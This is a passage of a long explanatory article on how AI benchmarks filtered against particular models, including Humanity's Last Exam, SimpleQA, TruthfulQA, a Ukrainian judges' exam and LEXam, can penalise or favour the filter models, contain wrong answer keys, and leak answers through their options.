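*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), a randomized study, found that training on such questions usually improved models' scores on other adversarial tests but lowered them on 12 varied, ordinary datasets. *Models in the Loop* (2021) reported a more favorable result, in which performance improved on new kinds of text and fell only slightly on standard questions.

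### Older models and few human-written tests

The 18 filters were models from about 2018 to 2021, none with more than 1.5 billion parameters. All of them had extra training for each task, whereas people now usually give a model instructions and perhaps a few examples. The researchers left out GPT-3 and other models of different designs. AFLite also works somewhat differently from simply discarding the questions a model answers correctly, as Ovcharov did in 2026 with a newer filter.

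There is less evidence on human-written tests. A new set costs far more to write than to filter, and only two of the 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had been filters for ANLI or AdversarialQA. Phang and colleagues therefore drew no firm conclusions about how much human-written tests disadvantage the filter model.

Results from later models suggest that a human-written test can still be useful for models unlike its filter. Madaan and colleagues tested six Llama and Mistral models from 2023 and 2024 on ANLI's third round. The larger models in each family scored higher than the smaller ones, as expected, and none scored above 70%. Other tests of this kind have become outdated faster. Sung and colleagues compared skilled people with skilled models released over several years on four sets of adversarial questions. On two of the sets, the models had been ahead since 2022.

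*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, used several models to filter its conversations. The paper checked whether models from the same families scored too high as a result, which would be the opposite of the penalty described here. It compared 15 models from those families with three others and found no significant difference. With only three models in the second group, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

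## Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions that frontier models had to fail

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, each included only if several leading language models failed to answer it correctly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released it in January 2025. As with ANLI, people wrote the questions and models filtered them. But HLE's writers were mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, and the filter used as many as six models from three companies.

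Nearly 1,000 people contributed. Mathematics makes up 41% of the test, and the rest ranges from chemistry to classics. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in hummingbirds supports. About three-quarters of the questions require a short exact answer, and the others are multiple-choice with at least five options.

### The submission rule

According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the organizers' website gave each proposed question to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Questions without images also went to OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-answer question could be included only if every model got it wrong, though one model was allowed to answer a multiple-choice question correctly.

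The looser rule for multiple-choice questions allows for lucky guesses. If six models guess independently among five options, the chance that all six miss is 0.8⁶, or 26%. A rule requiring every model to miss would therefore have rejected most questions that no model could answer except by guessing. Allowing one correct guess raises the chance of acceptance to 66%.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions the models would fail, and produced about 13,000 such questions. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the writer to revise the question, for example by changing the number of answer options. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the writers improve their questions, and organizers and expert reviewers chose the final set. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each, and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with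 an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

The reviewers checked whether a question was clear and followed the guidelines. They did not have to verify the whole solution if that would take more than five minutes, so they could approve a question with a wrong answer key.

The first version of *Humanity's Last Exam* had 3,000 questions. According to Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for the test, the organizers reached the final 2,500 after getting feedback from users and removing questions that were easy to answer with a web search. They also kept a private set of questions to check whether developers were tuning their models to the public ones.

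### Why the screening models score above zero

The scores below come from the *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which the two organizations published with the contributors. OpenAI's o3-mini compared each answer with the answer key.

| Model | Part in the screening | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Filter model | 2.7% | 89% |
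| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Filter model | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Filter model | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | Filter model | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | None | 8.5% | 73% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | None, but a later relative of a filter model | 7.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None, but a later relative of a filter model | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | None, but a later relative of a filter model | 25.3% | 50% |

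The filter models had failed every exact-answer question during screening, so they could earn points on those questions only by answering differently the second time. They had more chances on multiple-choice questions, because one filter model could have been right during screening and the others could guess correctly later. The organizers could have retested the models and removed the questions they then answered correctly, but chose to leave them in.

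A model that guessed on the multiple-choice questions and missed everything else would score up to about 5%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored below that on the whole test. They seem to have chosen some of the same wrong options as they did during filtering, much as RoBERTa did on the ANLI rounds it had filtered.

The organizers acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". They add that the models' true minimum ability on these questions is unknown, and that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. For instance, a score could rise from 3% to 5% because a model's answers vary more.

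DeepSeek R1 is the only model in the table from a company with no part in the screening. Its score was within the margin of error of o1's, so these results show no obvious penalty for having been a filter. They do not rule one out, because nobody knows which of the two models would have scored higher on similar questions that had not been screened. R1's low score suggests that it shared many of the filter models' failures. Most of the 70,000 attempts did not get past the screen, so at least one filter model could probably answer a large share of the proposed questions, and R1 could probably have answered many of them too.

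### Scores in 2026

Later models have done far better. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces these results from Scale AI, dated May 1, 2026. The last column is 100 minus the model's accuracy, which is roughly what its calibration error would be if it had stated 100% confidence every time.

| Model | Developer | Developer's models used in screening? | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
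|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | Yes | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | Yes | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | No | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Yes | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | No | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| GLM 4.5 | Z.ai | No | 8.3% | 79% | 92% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Mistral AI | No | 4.5% | 77% | 95% |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | No | 4.4% | 80% | 96% |

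Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three families used for screening, show no visible disadvantage and hold three of the top four places. But they might lead by more on a comparable test without screening, and a penalty of a few points would not be visible here. The lower half of the table also includes older models, which makes the gap between families look larger than it is.

Any penalty may well have faded. Phang and colleagues found theirs when the filter and the tested model shared a base model, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro is several generations removed from Gemini 1.5 Pro. HLE also used several filters at once, so no single model's weaknesses determined the whole selection. Developers have had access to the public questions since the release, which is why the organizers list later models in a separate table. If some questions entered a model's training data, they could raise its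 score and hide a penalty.

### What the calibration errors mean

The organizers prompted each model to give a confidence from 0% to 100% with its answer. They argue that a model that does badly on HLE should recognize its uncertainty instead of giving wrong answers confidently. This is reasonable to an extent, since a model that can't reliably answer questions about hummingbird anatomy could state 10% confidence in its count of the tendons and look well calibrated however the organizers had chosen the questions.

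But selecting questions that a model got wrong makes it look overconfident even if it is well calibrated on ordinary questions, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The organizers say that the low scores are partly by design. They say this only about accuracy, but it applies to the calibration errors too. GPT-4o's 89% calibration error is close to the maximum possible for a model that gets 2.7% right. GPT-4o was very confident on these questions, most of which it had already failed, but this doesn't show that its confidence is 89 points too high in general.

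Selecting questions that a model got wrong cannot fully explain its high calibration error, since DeepSeek R1 had an error of 73% and was not used as a filter. The questions were still chosen to be difficult, though, and R1 probably shared many mistakes with the filter models. The scoring method may also add a little to the error, because the judge is instructed to record 100% confidence when a model states none.

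Calibration errors have fallen over time, partly because models answer more questions correctly. Gemini's error fell from 88% with version 1.5 Pro to 51% with version 3.1 Pro. A model with 3.1 Pro's accuracy that was certain of every answer would have an error of 54%, only slightly higher. GPT-5.4 Pro had nearly the same accuracy but an error of 38%, which suggests that it stated lower confidence on at least some of the questions it missed.

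### Wrong keys

A filter that keeps questions models fail will keep those with wrong answer keys along with the hard ones, because a model's correct answer to them is marked wrong. HLE's filter could remove a question with a wrong key only if a model made the same mistake as the question's writer.

Suppose that the answer key was wrong in 3% of HLE's 70,000 screening attempts, or 2,100, and that all of these passed the screening. They would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. This simplifies the real process, in which some attempts were revisions of the same question and the reviewers removed some bad questions. Still, the surviving questions could contain many errors even if contributors were careful.

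FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, audited the chemistry and biology questions in 2025 using human reviewers and AI analysis. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse found about 29% of the questions had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published research. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

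The organizers responded with a review of their own, covering a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. The organizers gave three reasons for requiring more than that:

- One reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed and that supported the answer.
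- Some questions draw on the writer's own experiments, which outsiders may be unable to check in the literature.
- Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the given options, while outside reviewers looked for proof that the answer was correct on its own.

The first point explains much of the gap between the two audits. The second is a weaker defense of the test, because even if an answer that outsiders cannot check is right, anyone using the scores has to take it on trust.

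The organizers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the whole public set, or about 385 of 2,500. That is nearly twice as many as o1 answered correctly, and a perfect model might score only around 85%. The organizers ran two audits of 200 questions each, in which students from top US universities solved the questions in full. Between the audits, the organizers fixed similar problems across the test. They consider the disagreement rate comparable to that of other well-known benchmarks.

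A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found more problems. Experts checked all 2,500 questions with help from language models. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain because they could not establish whether the question and answer were valid. Not every revised question had a wrong answer key, since some revisions changed only the formatting or the written solution, which does not affect a model's score.

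Many answer keys were wrong, though. Among the questions that failed the first check, the experts judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers invalid. One question asked about speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. If the same model does both jobs, the theoretical acceptance rate is exactly 1, but the key gave a rate below 1 because of small numerical differences between computer operations. Another key gave the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of damage that causes complete paralysis of the nerve controlling most eye movements.

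Zhai and colleagues then tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions, and gave full results for seven. "Repaired" here means they had changed the question or its answer key.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
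| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the repaired questions, which implies that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had their text or answer key changed. Every model also scored higher on the repaired questions than on the whole revised test. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, got 43% of the repaired questions right but only 29% of all questions. One would expect this if many of the repaired questions had entered HLE because of their flaws and were never especially hard.

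Calibration error fell by 7 to 10 percentage points on the full test, and GPT-5.2's fell from 63% to 28% on the repaired questions. Some of the models' apparent overconfidence on HLE therefore came from confidence in correct answers that were scored as wrong.

The revised keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give, because models helped check the answers and propose repairs. The researchers also all work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen. However, they left the final decisions to human experts, and Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals did. The wrong keys had lowered all seven models' scores a good deal but had little effect on their ranking. The only change in order was that a tie between Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max became a gap of 0.6 points.

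The organizers have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will update with corrections and new questions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists another successor, HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Scores on these versions are not directly comparable with scores on the original.

### Two earlier tests with looser screening

*TruthfulQA*, the test about common misconceptions, had used one model as a partial filter. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that they thought some people would answer falsely and tried them on the largest version of GPT-3. They removed most of the questions it answered truthfully, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they did not try on the model.

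The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the 817 questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, which the researchers attributed to larger models learning more of the falsehoods that people write. Screening against a very large model could produce a similar pattern, because it selects questions that large models get wrong. But the pattern also appeared in the family of GPT-J, an open model that was not used in the screening. The six-billion-parameter version was 17% less truthful than a much smaller model in that family. This makes the researchers' explanation more likely but doesn't prove it, because GPT-J may share some of GPT-3's mistakes. The 380 unscreened questions allow a fairer comparison between GPT-3 and other models, although experience with GPT-3 influenced those too.

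SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 short factual questions used in several of the calibration studies above, had a weaker rule. Wei and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, showed each question writer four answers from OpenAI models, and the writer could keep the question if at least one was wrong. All four answers came from versions of GPT-4 until near the end of data collection, when the researchers replaced one version with GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier. A second person then answered each question independently, and the researchers kept it only if the two people agreed. This check directly targets wrong answer keys, and it is much easier to do for a question about a date or a name than for one that takes an expert hours to solve.

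A SimpleQA question still qualified if a GPT-4 model answered it correctly three times out of four. This rule therefore removes far fewer of a model's successes than HLE's does, and GPT-4o scored 38%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no part in the screening, scored 29% but declined to answer about a third of the questions. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude got about 44% right and GPT-4o about 38%. The screening may have lowered GPT-4o's result on both measures, so neither is a neutral comparison of the two developers' models.

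## A Ukrainian judges' exam filtered against one model and given to others

The models that screened Humanity's Last Exam were given each question in full, but a filter model can also be given only the answer options, to find items whose options give away the answer. In 2026, Ovcharov used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to filter an exam for Ukrainian judges this way. Given only the options of the remaining items, Haiku scored below chance, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still picked the right option about half the time.

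### The exam

In July 2024, Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges published the questions and official answer keys for its written exam. Candidates were competing for 550 vacant appellate judgeships, according to the commission's *Рішення № 260/зп-24* (Decision No. 260, 2024). Ovcharov extracted 11,990 items from the 1,672 published pages. The items cover general legal knowledge and administrative, commercial, criminal and civil law. Each has four options, most of which are legal statements that make sense on their own, as in the first section's item about what a child under 14 may do.

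Simple tricks earn low scores on this exam. Always answering A scores 28.9%, and always choosing the option with the most words scores 30.1%. Haiku scored 38.3% with the question hidden.

One possible explanation was that the examiners had copied the right answers from the law and made up the wrong ones. Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option. In 19.6% of items, exactly one of the four options turned up, and it was the correct answer about 65% of the time. Ovcharov reports an accuracy of 12.8% for this method, but that counts all the other items as wrong. Guessing at random on those would raise the score to about 33%, so copied wording is a better clue than the published figure suggests. Still, it doesn't seem to be the main clue. In a small pilot, Haiku did better when the correct answer appeared word for word in the law, but Anthropic's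 larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse, and neither difference was statistically clear.

### How Haiku filtered it

Ovcharov showed Haiku the four options of each item in eight random orders, without the question, and asked which was most likely to be correct. If Haiku picked the correct option at least five times out of eight, Ovcharov removed the item. Random guessing would reach five on only 2.7% of items. Haiku picked the correct option all eight times on 1,419 items, while random guessing would do so on fewer than one item in the whole exam, on average.

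The filter kept 8,128 items, or 67.8%. They include nearly all of the 3,517 items on which Haiku never picked the key in eight tries, which make up about 43% of the kept set. Guessing would miss the key all eight times on only 10% of items, so on many of these the options must have led Haiku to a particular distractor. This explains why Haiku scored 20.4% on the kept items with the question hidden, below the 25% expected by chance, and why the low score doesn't mean that the options had stopped influencing its answers.

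### Correcting for position habits

In August 2026, Ovcharov gave the kept items to Haiku and 12 other models, from eight companies in all, again without the questions. This time each model received the options once, in their printed order, so a tendency to favor one letter could affect its score.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, more than all but two of the other models. But it answered A on 92% of the items, and A is the key on 29.0% of them. To find out what such a habit earns by itself, Ovcharov multiplied the share of the model's answers at each position by the share of keys there, and added up the results:

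(0.92 × 0.290) + (0.00 × 0.245) + (0.07 × 0.241) + (0.01 × 0.223) = 0.286

With unrounded shares, the figure is 28.7%. Llama's blind accuracy is only 0.5 percentage points higher, so the content of the options contributed almost nothing to it. The correction can also make a model look better. Sonnet answered D on 42% of the items, but D is least often the correct answer, so Sonnet's letter preferences alone would have given it an accuracy of only 23.8%.

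Ovcharov checked the correction on three models by moving the key to each of the four positions in turn on 400 of the kept items. A model that ignores the content finds the key exactly as often as it picks that position, so its four accuracies add up to 100% and average 25%, however strongly it favors one position. Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 12.2% with the key at A to 65.0% with the key at D, and averaged 35.7%. GPT-5.6 averaged 50.2%. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which is within the margin of error of chance.

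*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* proposes a different correction, a score based on how far the question shifts the probabilities a model gives the options.

### What other models could still answer

Ovcharov tested five more models in November 2026. The table shows the main results from both rounds, all with the question hidden. The last column is in percentage points, calculated from unrounded figures.

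| Model | Tested | Blind accuracy | Expected from position habit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | August | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | November | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | November | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | November | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | November | 26.7% | 25.1% | +1.6 |
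| Mistral Large 3 | November | 25.3% | 23.7% | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | August | 25.7% | 24.2% | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | August | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (filter model) | August | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

The filter worked for the other eight, weaker models from August, which all scored within 1.4 points of what their position habits alone would give them. Ovcharov also tested the August models on a sample of 200 removed items, and all except Llama 3.1 8B scored between 52% and 80% without the question. Combining the removed and kept items in proportion suggests that, on the whole exam, Nova Pro would have scored about 37% blind and GPT-5.6 about 60%. Filtering lowered Nova Pro's score to 23%, but GPT-5.6's only to 51.5%. Using Haiku as the filter removed clues that nearly every model could use, but missed most of those that GPT-5.6 could use.

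These results did not depend much on how Ovcharov prompted the models. Across five prompts, GPT-5.6's blind accuracy on a sample of 400 kept items ranged from 46% to 52%, and Sonnet's from 31% to 34%. Replacing the answer letters with Cyrillic letters or numbers made little difference.

Ovcharov suspects that blind accuracy will keep rising as models improve, so filtering with today's models won't work against later ones. Across 11 of the August models, the correlation between accuracy with and without the question was 0.916. But that correlation comes mostly from GPT-5.6 and Sonnet, since the other nine gained almost nothing from seeing the options alone. The study also covers only one exam and one filter model, so it proves only that this kind of filter can fail against a stronger model.

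Ovcharov advises builders to filter with several models from different companies and accept that fewer items will remain. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes such a filter for tests with enough questions per passage. The filter removes every question that two of three models answer correctly without the passage. Several models would probably catch more clues than Haiku did, but they would still miss any that only a stronger model can use.

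### Legal knowledge or memory?

Models have been able to answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone for some time. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that in 11 of 12 cases, models shown only the options did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 newer models this way on well-known tests, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on the school science test ARC.

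The researchers also read the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, the models' guesses at the question matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when they chose the right option and 9% of the time when they chose a wrong one. Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, but the reasoning here passed several checks. For example, when the researchers duplicated an option or replaced one with "banana", the models either mentioned the change or switched their answer.

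On the Ukrainian exam, a model could likewise notice that an option names the wrong authority or deadline. That takes legal knowledge, but not the ability to apply it to the question. Lawyers might do the same. Ovcharov did not give people the options without the questions, so nobody knows whether GPT-5.6's score of 51.5% is unusual or about what a good Ukrainian judge would get.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the difference between models. When Ovcharov told Sonnet to reason step by step, its accuracy with the question rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Without the question, it rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek R1 wrote far more reasoning than Sonnet and gained almost nothing from the options.

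The models could also have memorized the exam, which had been public for two years. One of Ovcharov's two tests for this used GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly end before the exam was published. GPT-4o scored only 1.2 points above what its habit of favoring certain answer positions would earn. But it is also a weaker model, so the small margin could reflect lower ability rather than not having seen the exam.

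For the second check, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked the model to reproduce it word for word. The examiners had invented the distractors, so a model can't work out their exact wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close on 8.6% of 406 items and GPT-5.4 on 6.4%, so some of the exam may have been in their training data. Neither model was more likely to answer those items correctly without the question, although the samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect. Even if Gemini had answered all of them from memory, this would raise a score based on guessing by at most about 6.5 points, far less than its excess of 24. However, a model might remember an answer key without the distractors, and Ovcharov did not run this check on GPT-5.6 or Sonnet.

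### Do the kept items carry Haiku's signature?

Haiku often picked a distractor on the kept items, so a model with similar tendencies should pick many of the same wrong options. To test this, Ovcharov measured how often each of the other 12 August models agreed with Haiku's blind choices. Ten of them agreed 42–53% of the time. Models that agreed with Haiku more often tended to have a larger gap between their blind accuracy on removed items and on kept items, with a correlation of 0.892.

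That correlation depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B. Because this model nearly always answered A, it agreed with Haiku only 18% of the time and scored about the same on both sets of items. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.577. With 11 models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.03 to 0.87, so the relationship could be chance.

Some of the agreement also comes from models favoring the same answer letters. Haiku answered B on 44% of the kept items and Mistral's Pixtral Large on 46%. Two models that chose letters at the same rates as these two, without reading the options, would agree about 31% of the time, rather than the 25% that Ovcharov used as a baseline. Pixtral's actual agreement with Haiku was 53%, the highest of any model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives about 16%, close to its actual agreement with Haiku.

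Nova Pro, Nova 2 Lite and Google's Gemma 3 12B provide better evidence of a signature. All three scored 1.2 to 1.4 points below the score expected from their position habits, and the gaps are statistically clear. They suggest that the filter left distractors that mislead other models as well as Haiku, but the effect is small.

Agreement with Haiku does not track which company made the model either. Sonnet comes from the same company but agreed with Haiku 42% of the time, less often than nine of the other 11 models did. This is partly because Sonnet correctly answered more of the questions that Haiku got wrong, and each of those counts as a disagreement. Still, the filter did not hurt Sonnet the most, as a test builder might have expected for a model related to Haiku.

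Filtering didn't lower Haiku's score more than every other model's on the ordinary test either. Ovcharov gave the models samples of the kept and removed items with the questions shown. Weighting the samples by the share of exam items kept and removed gives an estimate of how much filtering lowered each model's score. Haiku's fell by about 7 points, from 65% to 57.5%. The scores of Gemma 3 12B and Mistral's Ministral 8B fell by about 9, Sonnet's fell by about 5, and GPT-5.6's stayed at 96%. The penalty that Phang and colleagues found does not appear here, probably because Haiku could still answer many of the kept items once it saw the question.

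### Attempts to repair the options

Ovcharov also tried replacing distractors instead of removing items. The first replacements were true legal statements, taken from the correct answers to other items in the same area of law and matched for type and length. All four options then stated real law, so a model could no longer find the answer by ruling out invented law.

On 197 items, this lowered Sonnet's blind accuracy from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below chance, while its accuracy with the question fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%. When Ovcharov chose borrowed statements similar to the question, they also resembled one another, which made the key the odd one out. Choosing statements similar to the key produced the opposite clue. No version brought blind accuracy to 25%.

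Ovcharov argues that a test with 16.8% blind accuracy is as easy to exploit as one with 38.6%, because someone could reverse Sonnet's choices. With four options this is an exaggeration, since a person who ruled out Sonnet's choice and guessed among the other three would be right 27.7% of the time, hardly better than the 25% expected by chance. However, the repaired items are still biased against models that choose as Sonnet does.

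In the second attempt, Sonnet wrote the distractors, another model checked that they were wrong, and Ovcharov filtered the resulting items. Sonnet then picked the correct answer without seeing the question on 43 of 113 items (38.1%), compared with 31 (27.4%) when the same items had their human-written distractors. Sonnet may have recognized and avoided its own writing, which would raise its score on a test it had helped to write. But the confidence intervals overlap (29.6% to 47.3% and 20.1% to 36.3%), so the difference may be chance.

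Even if the difference were clear, other models would have to be tested for comparison. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* found that distractors from different models tend to be alike, so any model might be able to spot a human-written key among three machine-written distractors.

Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, made such a comparison for a test about silent videos of young children. In 896 of its questions, an expert had written one distractor and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B had written the other two. If Qwen models could recognize and avoid distractors written by a model in their family, more of their mistakes would fall on the expert's. The expert's distractor drew 21.0% of Qwen models' mistakes and 22.9% of other models' mistakes, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Both groups therefore chose each Qwen-written distractor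 more often, on average, than the expert's, and Qwen models showed no sign of avoiding them. Huynh and colleagues note that this does not rule out other kinds of family bias. It also leaves Ovcharov's result for Sonnet unresolved, but the risk is easy to avoid, and Ovcharov advises test builders not to have a model write distractors if they plan to test its family.

Fixing items by hand can work, at least in single cases. Balepur and colleagues describe an ARC question about which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the answer, the car engine, without seeing the question by choosing the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

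### Why LEXam's options give nothing away

Ovcharov ran the same blind test on LEXam, a set of questions from law exams at the University of Zurich. On its 1,655 four-option items, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% without the question, while GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% and Sonnet 64.2% with it.

The difference lies in how the options work. A LEXam question contains a numbered list of legal statements, and the options only refer to them. A planet item in this format might ask which of these statements are true:

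> i. Venus takes longer to rotate than any other planet.
> ii. Venus has the longest day, counted from one sunrise to the next.
> iii. Jupiter rotates in under 24 hours.

The options would then be "only ii", "i and ii", "i and iii" and "none of the statements". A model given only these options has no claim about planets to evaluate. The longest option in LEXam's four-option items has 33 characters, while about 60% of the options in the Ukrainian exam are longer.

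Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXam*, also did not need a person or a language model to write distractors. They took the statements from the original exams and drew the wrong combinations at random from all possible combinations. This avoids a clue that can arise when someone writes the wrong combinations by hand and makes each a slight variation of the right answer, which leaves the right answer as the option most similar to the others. Both models' scores are slightly but clearly below 25%, so the models may have tended to avoid some combinations that were often correct.

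This format prevents a model from recognizing the answer, but the model can still eliminate options. Someone who knows only that statement ii is false can rule out two of the four planet options. Fan and colleagues tested seven models on 385 questions and varied the number of options while keeping the statements the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.6% with four options and 35.6% with all 32 possible combinations, and the other six models' scores also fell sharply.

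## Seven models sit mathematics and language tests they wrote

People supplied the answer keys for Humanity's Last Exam and the Ukrainian judges' exam, so no model could earn points by repeating a mistake it had put in the key. In *Silencer*, Yuan and colleagues had seven models write whole tests, including the answer keys, and gave every test to all seven. On average, the models did better on the tests they had written, mainly because their keys contained wrong answers that they gave again when they took the test.

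### From scores to self-bias

To calculate self-bias, the researchers first divide a model's score on its own test by the reference models' average. They call this ratio the model's *relative performance*. They then subtract the model's relative performance on a human-made test. They use the same method to calculate a model's bias on tests that other models wrote.

Self-bias is a share of the reference models' average score, so a self-bias of 0.103 does not mean 10.3 percentage points. If the reference models average 60% on the generated test, the model scores 0.103 × 60 = 6.2 points higher than it would if it had kept the same ratio to them as on the human-made test. If they average 40%, the difference is 4.1 points.

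### How the models wrote their tests

The seven models wrote their tests with BenchMaker, the same research group's system, described in the first section. Given a short description of the task, the model lists attributes that a question can have, such as its topic or the number of reasoning steps. BenchMaker picks values for these at random before each question. The model then writes several candidate questions, and BenchMaker keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from the examples in the prompt. BenchMaker then runs its checks on the answer key, but some flawed questions remain. Yuan and colleagues read 80 BenchMaker items and found three with wrong keys and three with confusing questions.

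The human-made reference tests were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, which the study uses to represent language understanding. The version of BenchMaker that *Silencer* builds on writes multiple-choice questions even for mathematics, and Yuan and colleagues had converted MATH to that format for comparison. Each model wrote 350 mathematics questions, 50 for each of seven branches, and 650 language understanding questions, 50 for each of 13 MMLU-Pro subjects.

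### Who gained

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, but the models differed widely. In the table, "leak suspected" marks models whose training data seemed to include questions from the human-made test.

| Model | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language | Correct keys, mathematics | Leak suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.39 | 0.13 | 83.3% | Neither |
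| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.14 | 0.027 | 90.0% | MMLU-Pro |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.092 | 0.12 | 91.2% | Neither |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.058 | 0.11 | 81.9% | Neither |
| GPT-4o | 0.057 | 0.013 | 89.3% | MMLU-Pro |
| QwQ-32B | 0.008 | −0.006 | 92.7% | Both |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.021 | 0.006 | 85.5% | Both |

More than half of the total in mathematics comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without it, the average for the other six is 0.056. Some of the smaller values could also be chance. On 350 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, which is 0.04 on this scale if the reference models also average 60%. (The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since all the models answer the same questions.)

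Inaccurate answer keys alone don't predict which model gains most. Qwen-Plus wrote the least accurate mathematics keys but had a self-bias of only 0.058. A wrong key helps the model that wrote it only if that model repeats the mistake when it takes the test.

Several models, including DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B in both mathematics and language, had a negative bias on most of the generated tests, regardless of which model wrote them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to leaked questions. If a model has seen MATH problems in training, its relative performance on MATH is too high, and subtracting that figure makes every generated test look unfavorable to it. They checked this with ConStat, which predicts a model's score on the human-made test from how various models do on synthetic ones, and flags the model if it scores significantly higher than predicted. The models it flagged were the ones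 with the negative biases.

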